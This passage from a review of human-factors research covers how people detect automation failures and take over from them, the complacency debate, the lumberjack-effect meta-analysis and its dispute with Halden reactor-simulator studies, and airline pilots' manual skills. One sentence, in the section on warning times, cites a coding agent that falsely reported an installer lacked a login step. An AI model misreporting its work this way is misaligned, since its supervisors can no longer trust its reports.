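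To separate the effects of control and workload, they tested five students in basic flight training. The students used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched an autopilot do it about as accurately. The stick normally controlled mainly the cursor's speed, but after a simulated failure it controlled mainly the cursor's acceleration. Each 150-second trial contained several failures (four or six in the practice trials). If the student did not respond to a failure within six seconds, the system returned to normal. In some trials, the students also used their other hand to keep a second, unstable cursor centred.

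All five students responded faster when they were steering, but on average they also missed more failures. The table gives the average share of failures they detected, based on about 30 failures per student in each condition.

| Extra task | Steering | Watching the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69% |
| Easier | 40% | 64% |
| Harder | 35% | 52% |

The students gave slightly more false alarms while watching than while steering. With no extra task, they reported a failure in about 14 percent of the six-second periods that had none while watching, compared with 12 percent while steering. Wickens and Kessel describe steering as only slightly less accurate than watching, on a measure that takes false alarms into account. They conclude that steering was the better role for detecting failures because the responses were much faster.

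Whether that is true outside the laboratory depends on the consequences of a miss. In the experiment, a missed failure lasted six seconds. In a plant, it could last until the next check, and the harm from the extra misses might well outweigh the benefit of faster responses to the other faults.

The recordings suggested that the faster responses came from the students feeling their own hand movements change. The evidence on spare attention is less consistent. Adding a second task made detection worse in both roles. Making that task harder made steering less accurate but had no consistent further effect on the combined speed and accuracy of detection. In a conference paper based on three people, Wickens and Kessel (1977) report that the advantage of steering grew with workload, but the results from the five students do not clearly show this.

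*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) tested 18 people and found that those controlling the system detected failures faster and more accurately than those watching it. Practice at controlling the system also made people better at detecting failures when they later watched it, but practice at watching did not help people who later took control.

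This may explain why the watchers detected more failures in the earlier experiment. All five students had practised both roles, so they already knew how the system felt to control by hand when they watched the autopilot. An operator who has never run the process by hand would lack that advantage. The finding supports Bainbridge's worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

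### Watching a machine while doing something else

Supervisors usually have other work to do while the automation runs. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied this with a simulated cockpit in which people did three tasks on one screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the right levels, and watched four meters for out-of-range readings.

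In their main experiment on missed failures, 24 adults aged 19 to 43 did the first two tasks by hand while a computer monitored the meters. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the meter and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

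Half the participants had a computer whose reliability never changed. For some, it always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent), and for the others it caught 9 (56 percent). The rest had a computer that switched between these two levels every ten minutes. All the participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but the experimenters had also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

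Participants completed four half-hour sessions. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the group with varying reliability noticed more failures in every later ten-minute block. Its detection rate soon passed 80 percent, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring without warning. The constant group then improved, but its detection rate never reached the other group's.

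The researchers think people probably form an early opinion of a machine and keep questioning it only if its performance varies. As they expected, the groups started out level and then drifted apart. They were surprised that results did not differ significantly between people whose constant computer missed two malfunctions every ten minutes and people whose computer missed seven. With only about six people at each of these failure rates, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

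A more reliable computer can leave more malfunctions uncorrected if its supervisor stops watching for them. Over 20 minutes, the computer whose reliability varied missed nine malfunctions, and the one with constant high reliability missed four. A supervisor who caught 80 percent of the nine would leave about two uncorrected. The more reliable computer's supervisor would have to catch 55 percent of the four to leave as few.

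Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report the same difference, which became substantial after about 20 minutes under automation. In a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 participants, watching the meters was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied, so the misses came from the combination of steady automation and other work.

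Mackworth's participants, by contrast, missed signals even though they had no other task. The difference may be due to how long the signals lasted. A skip of the pointer was over at once, whereas a faulty meter stayed off centre for up to ten seconds, so someone whose attention wandered briefly could still notice the fault.

People also miss less obvious faults in automation. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants had to watch for odd behaviour in whichever of the three tasks the computer was performing, and report it after a ten-minute block. They reported half of the slow drifts in the automatic steering, 40 percent of the late responses to the meters and a quarter of the late pump shutdowns. They may have noticed others but forgotten them by the end of the block.

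One possible remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that this improved people's monitoring of the automation, whether a model set the handover in advance or the person's own performance triggered it. Bainbridge proposed a spell of hands-on control in each shift mainly to preserve skill, but it may also help people notice failures.

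### A single failure

Missing two of 16 malfunctions in ten minutes is a poor record for a machine. At that malfunction rate, a computer that caught 99 percent would miss about one an hour, and much real equipment fails far less often than once an hour.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested people on automation that failed only once. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late in a half-hour session than when it came early, and detection was worse when people had other tasks to do. Even a short period of reliable automation can therefore make people less attentive.

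More recently, Foroughi and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, missing one target and reporting one that wasn't there. The miss was noticed by 34 percent of participants, and the false alarm by 67 percent. A false alarm gives the supervisor something to look at, whereas a miss leaves the display looking normal. People who didn't notice a mistake came to trust the system more, presumably because its work had seemed perfect to them.

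These experiments are closer to real supervision, but they yield less data. Experimenters can surprise each participant only once, and the participant either notices the failure or doesn't. If 9 of 18 people notice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 74 percent. Experiments with frequent failures give more precise rates, but their participants have learned to expect failures.

All these laboratory tasks also differ from an operator's job. Moray defines a failure as a lasting change that takes the system outside its normal range long enough to need human intervention. A fault that corrects itself after six or ten seconds gives people fewer chances to find it than a valve that stays stuck. On the other hand, a laboratory participant knows that the experimenter has probably arranged for something to go wrong. Moray also quotes the engineer Jens Rasmussen as saying that laboratory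 participants are relatively untrained and have little at stake, while operators are usually experts who can choose their own strategies. The detection rates from these experiments are therefore not estimates for any particular control room.

### When a miss counts as complacency

Parasuraman and colleagues presented the difference between their groups as the first clear evidence that complacency affects performance. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed this kind of inference in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They argued that even a perfect supervisor with several things to watch will miss some signals, because they can't look at one source while looking at another. A miss proves complacency only if the person checked less often than optimal. Someone who checks more often than that is sceptical, and can still miss a fault.

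Suppose a meter stays off centre for ten seconds during each fault and a supervisor glances at it every 20 seconds. The supervisor will catch only half of the faults, even if every glance is accurate. This 50 percent detection rate may reflect complacency if faults are serious and the other tasks can wait, or it may be the best anyone could do if checking the meter more often would let the aircraft drift off course.

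Settling the matter in the cockpit experiment would require knowing how often participants looked at the meters, which takes a record of their eye movements, and how often they should have looked. The right frequency depends on how serious each missed malfunction was compared with each lapse in steering or fuel management, and the 1992 report doesn't include that information. Participants were told to focus on the other two tasks, which suggests that the meters should even have come last.

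The original data still provide some evidence that the constant group could have done better. The group with varying reliability caught more failures without doing significantly worse at steering or managing fuel, so the extra vigilance seems to have interfered little with its other tasks. An optimal supervisor would also be expected to watch a computer that misses seven malfunctions more closely than one that misses two, but detection did not differ significantly between them. Both findings make it harder to explain the missed failures as a sensible way to save effort, though neither is conclusive, because an experiment with groups this small can fail to detect a real difference.

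In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain missed automation failures mainly in terms of attention. When automation and manual work compete, people shift attention to the manual work, and they tend to shift more after the automation has run without trouble for a while. They found this in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not prevent it. This account fits the finding that people caught almost everything when the meters were their only task.

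Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that counting glances is not enough, because people may look at a display without taking in what it shows. A supervisor who checked on schedule but no longer expected to see a fault would pass Moray and Inagaki's test. In terms of the models of checking, Moray and Inagaki ask whether the interval between checks is too long, while Parasuraman and Manzey add that the probability of detecting a fault at each check may also fall.

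Eye movements recorded by Foroughi and colleagues suggest that where people look matters for noticing failures. Participants who caught the automation's mistakes had looked at the central feed longer and more often than those who missed them. The recordings cannot show whether those who missed the mistakes were complacent, because nobody had worked out how often they should have looked.

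## Experiments on taking over after automation fails

After noticing a fault, an operator still has to find the cause, choose a response and carry it out. In the example of the stuck valve, this took another 12 minutes after the operator saw the temperature climb. Experimenters study these later stages by letting people work with automation, taking it away, and measuring how quickly and how well they carry on alone.

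### When a route planner fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants choose routes for car journeys with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. At the lowest of five levels, people chose without help. At the second, the system recommended a route and the person decided. At the third, the system chose a route but needed the person's consent, and at the fourth, it went ahead with its choice unless the person vetoed it. At the highest, it decided alone. Then the system failed, and everyone had to choose routes unaided.

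After the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than people who had been choosing for themselves. The delay was greater after full automation than after intermediate levels of automation.

Endsley and Kiris also tested situation awareness by asking questions about the journey. Scores on questions about basic facts did not differ between levels of automation, so the people using automation had evidently taken in the information. They did worse on questions about what those facts meant for the journey, especially under full automation.

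Endsley and Kiris blamed the shift from active to passive processing because of this pattern, since inattention or excess trust should have left people ignorant of the basic facts as well. Choosing a route requires a person to relate the distances and delays to each other, but a person watching a program choose can read the same figures without doing so.

Poor understanding and slow decisions occurred together, but the first may not have caused the second, because letting the system choose could have caused both. People who worked without help had also just been practising the route choice that everyone faced after the failure, so some of their advantage could have come from that practice rather than from a better understanding of the current journey.

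### Which parts of the job to keep

If passivity causes slow takeovers, leaving people part of the work should help. Kaber and Endsley tested this with the ten levels of their scale, from manual control to full automation. Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. There were too many boxes to eliminate all of them, so the students needed a strategy.

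Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed over all control three times, at random moments, for one minute each. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. The experimenters could compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation.

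Help with eliminating the boxes, which was the implementation part of the task, improved normal performance most. But the type of help affected how well students coped when the help stopped. The table compares three of the levels.

| Level | The student's part | While automation worked | After it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Plans, picks boxes one at a time and shares in eliminating them | Handled many more boxes than by hand | Recovered better |
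| Batch processing | Plans and queues boxes for the computer to eliminate | Handled many more boxes than by hand | Recovered more slowly and handled fewer boxes |
| Automated decision making | Shares the planning; the computer selects and eliminates | Let very few boxes reach the deadline | Recovered more slowly and handled fewer boxes |

Kaber and Endsley think that students who could queue boxes in advance were concentrating on future work and lost track of what was currently happening. The journal article *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) appears to describe the same experiment. In it, Endsley and Kaber conclude more broadly that automating implementation gives the largest benefit while the automation works, but that removing the person from implementation makes recovery worse.

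Students handled fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions took time. Performance depended little on who selected from the options. Giving the person and the machine a share of every task is therefore not necessarily a good compromise.

The 1997 article gives no recovery times, so it shows which levels were worse but not by how much. The evidence for each level is also limited. If the experimenters divided the 60 takeover trials evenly among the ten levels, each level had six trials and 18 one-minute takeovers. The automation also failed three times in ten minutes, far more often than most operators would experience, so the students had reason to expect another failure.

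The size of the effect matters when choosing between levels. Suppose batch processing raises output by 20 percent while the automation works and lowers it by 30 percent during a failure. It would still produce more overall unless the automation was out of action for at least 40 percent of the time. Batch processing is therefore better for ordinary output, even with quite unreliable automation. The case for action support depends on the harm a slow recovery causes, which could be far greater than the lost output if the failure leads to an irreversible step.

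*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes a common assumption that a medium degree of automation is best because it provides some help while keeping the person involved. It notes that only a few studies had tested this assumption systematically, with mixed results.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) studied the effect of leaving people a single action in an otherwise automated task. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator steered along a path, watched five lights and four gauges, and handled ground targets. In some trials, the computer found and identified each target and fired the weapon. In others, it left only the firing to the pilot. All the pilots flew both arrangements, with manual trials before, between and after them.

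Pilots responded faster to abnormal lights and gauges when they kept control of firing than when the targets were fully automated. Hancock had expected full automation to leave them with more attention for the other tasks. Having to fire didn't seem to slow the pilots' monitoring, and may even have helped it. Both kinds of automation reduced steering errors compared with fully manual flight.

Another possible explanation is that counting targets slowed the pilots' responses to the lights and gauges. Hancock had told them that they would have to report how many targets the fully automated targeting destroyed correctly, to make sure they kept watching it. The comparison also concerns work alongside automation, not how well pilots took over the targeting when it failed.

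### Understanding the situation and acting on it

Kaber and Endsley's results on situation awareness are hard to reconcile with those from the route planner. As in the earlier experiment, only questions about meaning showed a difference. But this time, students understood the state of their tasks better when the computer did some or all of the selecting, including under full automation. Automated decision making still led to slow recovery.

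Workload may explain the difference. When students under constant time pressure no longer have to select boxes, they have more time to study the screen. People choosing a route may already have had enough time to understand the journey, so automating the choice may mainly have removed a reason to think about the journey. Nobody tested this by running both tasks under the same time pressure.

Kaber and Endsley measured understanding and recovery in separate trials, so they could not tell whether a student who understood the situation at a given moment would have taken over well then. Freezing the simulation to ask questions and handing over control immediately afterwards would come closer to testing this, although the questions might remind people of what they had overlooked.

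Asking people what happened can also fail to reveal knowledge they used only briefly. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two kinds of AI alert in a task with severe time pressure. One kind gave less information about problems that people could resolve themselves, leaving more room for unexpected or upcoming ones. When participants' awareness was low, they detected 86.0 percent of problems using these alerts and 74.5 percent using the ordinary ones. Yet the beliefs they reported after each scene about what had happened were no more accurate overall.

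The questions came after the scene had ended, so they tested memory as well as understanding. Participants may have understood each problem long enough to click on it and then forgotten it. Freezing a simulation reduces the reliance on memory because the questions are about the current situation, but people still have to answer from memory. Poor answers are therefore weak evidence that someone could not have acted correctly with the display in front of them. Good answers do not guarantee a good takeover either, as the students with automated decision making showed.

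### Returning control at intervals

A designer can give people all of a job from time to time instead of permanently leaving them part of it. In adaptive automation, tasks move between the person and the machine as conditions change or on a schedule. This is a more flexible version of Bainbridge's suggestion that people take manual control for part of every shift.

In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored the automation better after temporarily taking back the task of watching engine gauges. This does not show that they would deal with a failure faster once they caught it.

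In his dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, David Kaber varied how long the person and the computer each had control. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined this kind of schedule with different levels of automation. Low levels, at which the computer mainly helped to carry out actions, gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but not performance.

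Longer automated spells helped people with a second task, watching a gauge, because the main task then took less of their attention. This is a reason to return control less often, which anyone setting the schedule has to weigh against what people gain from each manual spell.

Each handover can also disrupt the work. Hancock considers the disruption from taking, giving up and resuming manual control a serious problem for any long-term schedule of this kind, though the method could work well if the changes were smooth. If people need 40 seconds to settle after each change, a one-minute spell leaves only 20 seconds of normal practice, while a ten-minute spell leaves more than nine minutes. Frequent short spells could therefore keep people busy with handovers without giving them much useful experience.

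None of these schedules isolates the effect of time since a person last had control. In Kaber and Endsley's box experiment, takeovers came at random moments, so this time varied within each trial, but the 1997 article does not report whether longer gaps led to slower recovery. An experiment to isolate the effect would give everyone the same practice and only one unexpected failure, and vary only the gap before that failure. Like the experiments on noticing a single failure, it would need many participants.

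### How much warning people need

Some automation can warn people before it hands over control, and research on automated driving has measured how long they then need. Schwarz, in a paper for a vehicle-safety conference, cites data suggesting that a driver needs about 15 seconds to take back control from highly automated driving, and up to 40 seconds before the car is fully stable. Drivers react more slowly to a critical event when they have to take over from automation than when they are already driving.

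The gap between 15 and 40 seconds shows why the moment someone touches the controls is a poor measure of takeover. A driver who takes the wheel in time may still steer badly for another 25 seconds. In terms of late-correction loss, the correction has begun but not fully taken effect.

The typical takeover time is also not enough to decide how much warning to give, because some people take much longer than others. Suppose half of drivers take over within 10 seconds and one in 20 needs more than 30. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for response times and has a long tail of slow ones, a 15-second warning would be too short for about 27 percent of drivers, and a 20-second warning for about 15 percent. Reducing the failure rate to 5 percent would require a 30-second warning, three times the median.

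Earlier warnings have to rely on less certain signs of trouble, so they may cause more false alarms. They also require the automation to detect that it is about to fail. When the coding agent falsely reported that an installer lacked a login step, it gave no warning, so changing the warning time would not have helped its supervisor.

### Three causes of a poor takeover

People may take over badly because they do not know the current state of the process, do not understand the machine, or lack manual skill. In a 2000 presentation, Endsley listed trouble keeping track of the system's state separately from trouble understanding automation, which can come from its complexity or from a poor mental model of how it works. Loss of skill is a third problem, because an operator may know exactly what to do and still do it clumsily.

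Each cause needs a different remedy. A better display can show the current state, but it will not restore an operator's manual skill. Manual practice will not necessarily teach the operator when the automation is likely to fail.

An experiment could test how much not knowing the current state slows people who take over from automation. Half the participants would get an accurate briefing at the moment of failure, and everyone would need the same training and recent practice. The experiment should also include people who were already working by hand, because a briefing might help them too. Suppose people who were watching the automation take 30 seconds to recover without a briefing and 15 with one, including the time to read it, while people already working by hand take 12 and 11. The briefing reduces the watchers' disadvantage from 18 seconds to 4, so most of it came from not knowing the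 current state.

An operator can know the state and still misread it. In the stuck-valve example, an operator who saw both valve positions might think the second valve was faulty if they did not know that the controller would open it to compensate. To test for this, an experimenter could teach half the participants how the controller works, while giving everyone the same display and manual practice. The experiment should include some failures that require that knowledge and some that don't. If the teaching speeds recovery only from failures that require it, the untaught participants were slower on those failures because they did not understand the controller.

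Loss of skill takes longer to study. An experimenter could randomly assign trained operators to several months with or without regular manual practice and test both groups before and after. At each test, the experimenter would tell the operators what was wrong and which correction to make, so that the results depended only on how well they made it. A ten-minute trial is too short to show this loss, and students who are new to a task have little skill to lose. If they perform badly after watching automation, they may never have learned the task properly. Kaber and Endsley's box experiment therefore could not have measured skill decay.

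In adaptive automation, a period of manual control acts on all three causes at once. It updates people on the current state, shows them how the process responds and exercises their skill, so any of these could explain a later improvement. Varying when the manual period occurs would help to separate them. If manual control the day before a failure helps as much as manual control five minutes before it, the benefit cannot come from fresher knowledge of the current state.

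## Pooled results and tests with professional crews

Most takeover experiments are small, and pooling their results can reveal a pattern too weak to show reliably in any one of them. But many of the experiments tested students, so pooling cannot show whether trained professionals follow the same pattern. Researchers have disputed for several years whether they do.

### Eighteen experiments on one scale

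In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) of how the degree of automation affects human performance. They found 18 experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

To compare very different machines, they divided automation into four stages. Medical automation, for example, could draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms (acquiring information), combine them into a diagnosis (analysing it), recommend a treatment (selecting an action) or deliver the drug through a pump (implementing the action). A machine counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. In each experiment, they ranked manual work 0 and the machines from 1 upwards.

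The team also ranked the results, because few papers had reported effect sizes. Two conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is +1 if results rise with every step up in automation, −1 if they fall with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. If an experiment compares three machines and only the most automated one does significantly better than the other two, tau is 0.82.

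| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, little or no change in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, little or no change in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no change in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, no change in 4, better in 2 |

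"Performance after a breakdown" means how well people did a task by hand after its automation stopped completely. Overall, more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The routine benefit is well supported, but the harms to performance after a breakdown and to situation awareness are less certain. The team used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.03 for performance after a breakdown and just under 0.05 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would have doubled both values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05.

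Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. An experiment in which people took two seconds longer to recover could produce the same tau as one in which they took two minutes longer. A designer therefore cannot use the pooled results to estimate how much a higher degree of automation would increase the loss from late correction.

### When the machine starts choosing

Onnasch and her colleagues thought the harms rose most sharply when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. Six of the 18 experiments compared machines on both sides of that boundary. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when they have to work alone. That fits the slow decisions Endsley and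 Kiris saw after their route planner failed.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1.00, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. The team also found the boundary while searching the data for what might explain why the trade-off was stronger in some experiments than in others. They also looked at training, expertise, the number of tasks and the type of display, and a search like that can turn up a pattern by chance. The boundary is plausible but needs testing in experiments designed for it.

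They also concluded that no medium degree of automation is clearly best, since each increase seemed to add some risk. When recovery from a breakdown matters a great deal, they recommended keeping people involved in both choosing and carrying out actions.

### Students and professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) object that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic task that only partly matched it. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pooled pattern may hold for simple work, but they see little evidence for it in complex workplaces.

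Their case is strongest for performance after a breakdown. Of the four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured this, and it found no significant effect. All five negative results in the pooled analysis therefore came from students. Onnasch and her colleagues reported that expertise did not affect the trade-off, but they were unlikely to detect an effect with so few professionals.

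A single null result also does not show that professionals are unaffected by unreliable automation. The 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = 0.14), but the pooling method scores such a result as zero, as if there had been no difference. In one of the military experiments, the six participants also tended to perform more slowly with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16), though this experiment contributed no score for breakdowns to the pooled analysis.

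### Tests in reactor simulators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, had better data on professionals. Halden's full-scope simulator reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear plant, and licensed operators work in it as they would in a real control room. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four older simulator studies, three of them from Halden.

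In a 2009 study, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the process, using awareness and performance scores, simulator logs, video and interviews. A process expert also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers classified 17 cases as probable loss of track and 127 as showing no problem. After experts reviewed the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But every crew had highly automated equipment, so the study did not compare them with crews doing more by hand. A search for unusually bad moments would also miss a modest slowdown that affected everyone.

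A 1998 study raised doubts about whether anyone can rank degrees of automation in a real plant. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices had acted, for how long, and how much operators had done by hand. None of the many formulas they tried matched the experts' judgement, and they found they could justify almost any classification. This makes the pooled results hard to apply to a plant, because a designer must first know which of two systems is more automated.

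The other two studies deliberately varied the automation. At the French utility EDF, people followed plant procedures with different degrees of computer help. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, but automation had no significant effect on how people handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the computerized procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them at one point as mostly engineers and elsewhere as licensed operators, so it is unclear to what extent the study tested professionals.

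The main test took place at Halden in 2002. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) later presented it as a direct challenge to the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews of three carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of procedure automation. In every scenario a valve failed to close, though the valve and the reason differed.

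| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change |
| Task performance | No significant change |
| Workload | No significant change |
| Situation awareness score | Better |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse |

Jamieson and Skraaning gave most weight to the improvement in situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They discounted the operators' ratings because performance had not declined.

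### Did the automation fail?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the valve failed in this experiment but the automation, a system of computerized procedures, kept working. A tool that helps people manage faults could well make them better at managing a stuck valve, so the absence of harm is unsurprising. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop, suggest a wrong step or leave out something critical.

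Jamieson and Skraaning's own earlier tables support this objection. The tables list the experiment's performance result under routine performance and leave the column for return to manual control blank. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the 2020 article reports no measure of routine performance. Without measures of both routine performance and return to manual control, an experiment cannot show whether there is a trade-off between them.

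The result is still relevant to supervision because a supervisor often has to notice that equipment has failed while the automation carries on, as when the cooling-water valve stuck half shut. The Halden experiment gives some evidence that procedure automation does not make trained crews much worse at noticing such failures, but no evidence on how they would cope if the procedures disappeared.

The evidence on situation awareness is weak for a different reason. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements were. Wickens and colleagues note that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and that general knowledge of the plant would help operators with the ratings. A crew might also have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, even if they had been confused while it was happening.

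Wickens and colleagues think the operators' reports of difficulty deserved more weight. Professionals may notice a problem before it affects their results, or compensate for it with extra effort. But the ratings also had a statistical advantage. Judging by the published statistics, the analysis treated about 22 operators as separate cases, while only eight crews provided performance results. Operators in the same crew share the same events, so their ratings are not fully independent and are somewhat weaker evidence than the figures suggest.

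Eight crews are also too few to rule out a moderate effect on performance. Suppose the difference between a crew's response times with full automation and by hand has a standard deviation of 30 seconds across crews. If the eight differences average zero, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 25 seconds faster to 25 seconds slower with automation. An experiment of this size would detect a true slowdown of 15 seconds less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 34 crews, which would be hard to recruit from working power stations.

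The crews were probably also less surprised by failures in later scenarios. After a valve had stuck open in one scenario, they had reason to look for another stuck valve in the next, like participants in laboratory experiments with repeated failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. The Halden data cannot establish that, because they are also compatible with effects large enough to matter in an emergency. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a designer who applies the pooled results to a power station is relying mostly on data from students doing simpler work. Wickens and colleagues also say it is an open question whether those results apply to complex workplaces.

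### Other evidence from control rooms

At least one test with experts supported some of the laboratory findings. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues had experts use three levels of automation in a complex simulation of their work. They chose levels that were realistic for the job, which avoids some of the difficulty Jamieson and Skraaning had in classifying real automation.

A clearer display might help, but its benefits may depend on what the automation does. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing operators what automation was doing helped when it controlled individual plant components. A further experiment did not show the same benefit for automation that carried out procedures. Operators may need more than a view of its actions to supervise this more ambitious kind of automation well.

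Data from professional crews remain scarce. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has traditionally drawn on experiments at Halden, records of training scenarios and laboratory studies of novices outside the nuclear industry. It now also runs a nuclear test programme with both novices and people with operating experience, including formerly licensed operators. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how automating a procedure affects workload and trust. Those measures are useful to designers, but the dispute over the lumberjack effect is about what crews do after a failure. Halden has since begun simulator experiments on automation failures, using single operators instead of whole crews.

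### What airline pilots keep and lose

All these experiments measure the effects of a few hours of working with automation. Airline pilots work with it for their whole careers, so studying them can provide evidence about the slower loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. A second pilot did routine jobs on request but gave no advice and pointed out no errors.

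The pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, and by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot or the display. Yet their hand flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, errors were not significantly more common by hand than with the autopilot. The pilots flew the approach only by hand, and their results did not differ significantly with and without the display. Recent practice made no significant difference in either phase. Pilots had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

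Navigating without the flight management computer was much harder. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune a radio beacon, and 15 could fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Seven misjudged where to abandon it by two nautical miles or more. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

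The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
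| All airspeed readings were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost everyone noticed each fault, so the delay came mainly after detection. When the altimeter was faulty, all five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, eight pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, but the others set it off four to 13 times. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose as they should, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

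The pilots navigated without the computer from the start of the exercise, so they were not taking over from automation they had just been watching. Their errors therefore suggest weak skills more than an outdated picture of the situation. The results also fit the idea that automating choices has a particular drawback, because the flight management computer works out what comes next as well as steering towards it.

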